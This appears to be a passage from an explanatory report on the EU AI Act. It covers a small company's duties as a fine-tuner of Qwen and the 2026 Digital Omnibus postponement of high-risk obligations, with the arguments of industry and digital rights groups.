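Eustella must make clear to users that they are talking to a machine, which is easy for a product sold as an AI assistant. Eustella also further trained Alibaba's Qwen model, and a company that changes a general-purpose model enough becomes responsible for the changed version as its developer. The European Commission's guidelines set the threshold at roughly one third of the computing power used to train the original. Eustella very probably stayed far below that, so most of the duties for general-purpose models would not apply to it.

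Steinschaden's commercial interest in the Act is therefore mixed. Compliance takes time, which a small company can spare less easily than a large American competitor. But the Act's heaviest duties for AI models fall on the largest developers, and strict European rules may help a company that advertises European data processing.

### The Digital Omnibus

Most of the duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them in the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The Austrian law firm DORDA (2026) reported that negotiators reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #34* (2026), Parliament adopted the final text on 16 June and the Council, which represents the member states, on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

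| High-risk duties | Original start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The main argument for the delay is that the European standards bodies were running late with the technical standards. The Act requires, for example, that a high-risk system be suitably accurate, but it does not say how accurate software for sorting job applications has to be. Standards are supposed to turn such requirements into tests, and a company that follows them can presume it complies with the law. Without the delay, companies would have had to guess what the rules meant and risk a fine for guessing wrong.

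The Commission first wanted to link the start of the duties to the completion of the standards. German technology companies welcomed the extra time but wanted a date they could plan around.

The delay does little about the overlap between the AI Act and other EU laws, which may be a larger problem. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a policy brief published three weeks before the Commission's proposal, drew on interviews with companies that build high-risk systems or products based on general-purpose models. It concluded that the AI Act "itself is not the main obstacle". The companies struggled most where the Act overlapped with other EU laws, including those on medical devices, machinery and financial services. Small companies often could not tell which rules applied to them. The finding is more credible because the companies interviewed would benefit from weaker AI rules and so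 had reason to blame the Act.

This supports the critics who say that the Omnibus only gave companies more time. A small maker of diagnostic software has another year to prepare, but it must still work out how two sets of rules fit together. The longer study, Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, treats the complexity and accessibility of the standards as problems separate from their timing. A later deadline solves only the timing problem, and only if the standards are ready by then.

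Digital rights groups object for the opposite reason. The high-risk duties are meant to protect people such as job applicants, and an applicant rejected by faulty software in early 2027 will not have that protection. Data protection and anti-discrimination law still apply, but they mostly help after the harm, when the applicant may not know that software made the decision. The AI Act would have required the seller to look for such faults beforehand.

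The groups also see the delay as part of a wider retreat. Noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna, mainly criticised the Commission's parallel plan to loosen data protection law. EPRS (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, described the digital package as a first step, to be followed by a review of the combined effect of all EU digital laws. That review could address the overlaps that companies complain about, or it could be used to weaken more protections.

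According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the Omnibus loosened some rules but added a ban on apps that create fake nude images of people and on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. It also left the duties for the most powerful general-purpose models in force. Someone could welcome the Omnibus as relief for startups and still be very worried about losing control of AI, so even a clear comment from Steinschaden on the delay would not reveal what he thinks about existential risk.
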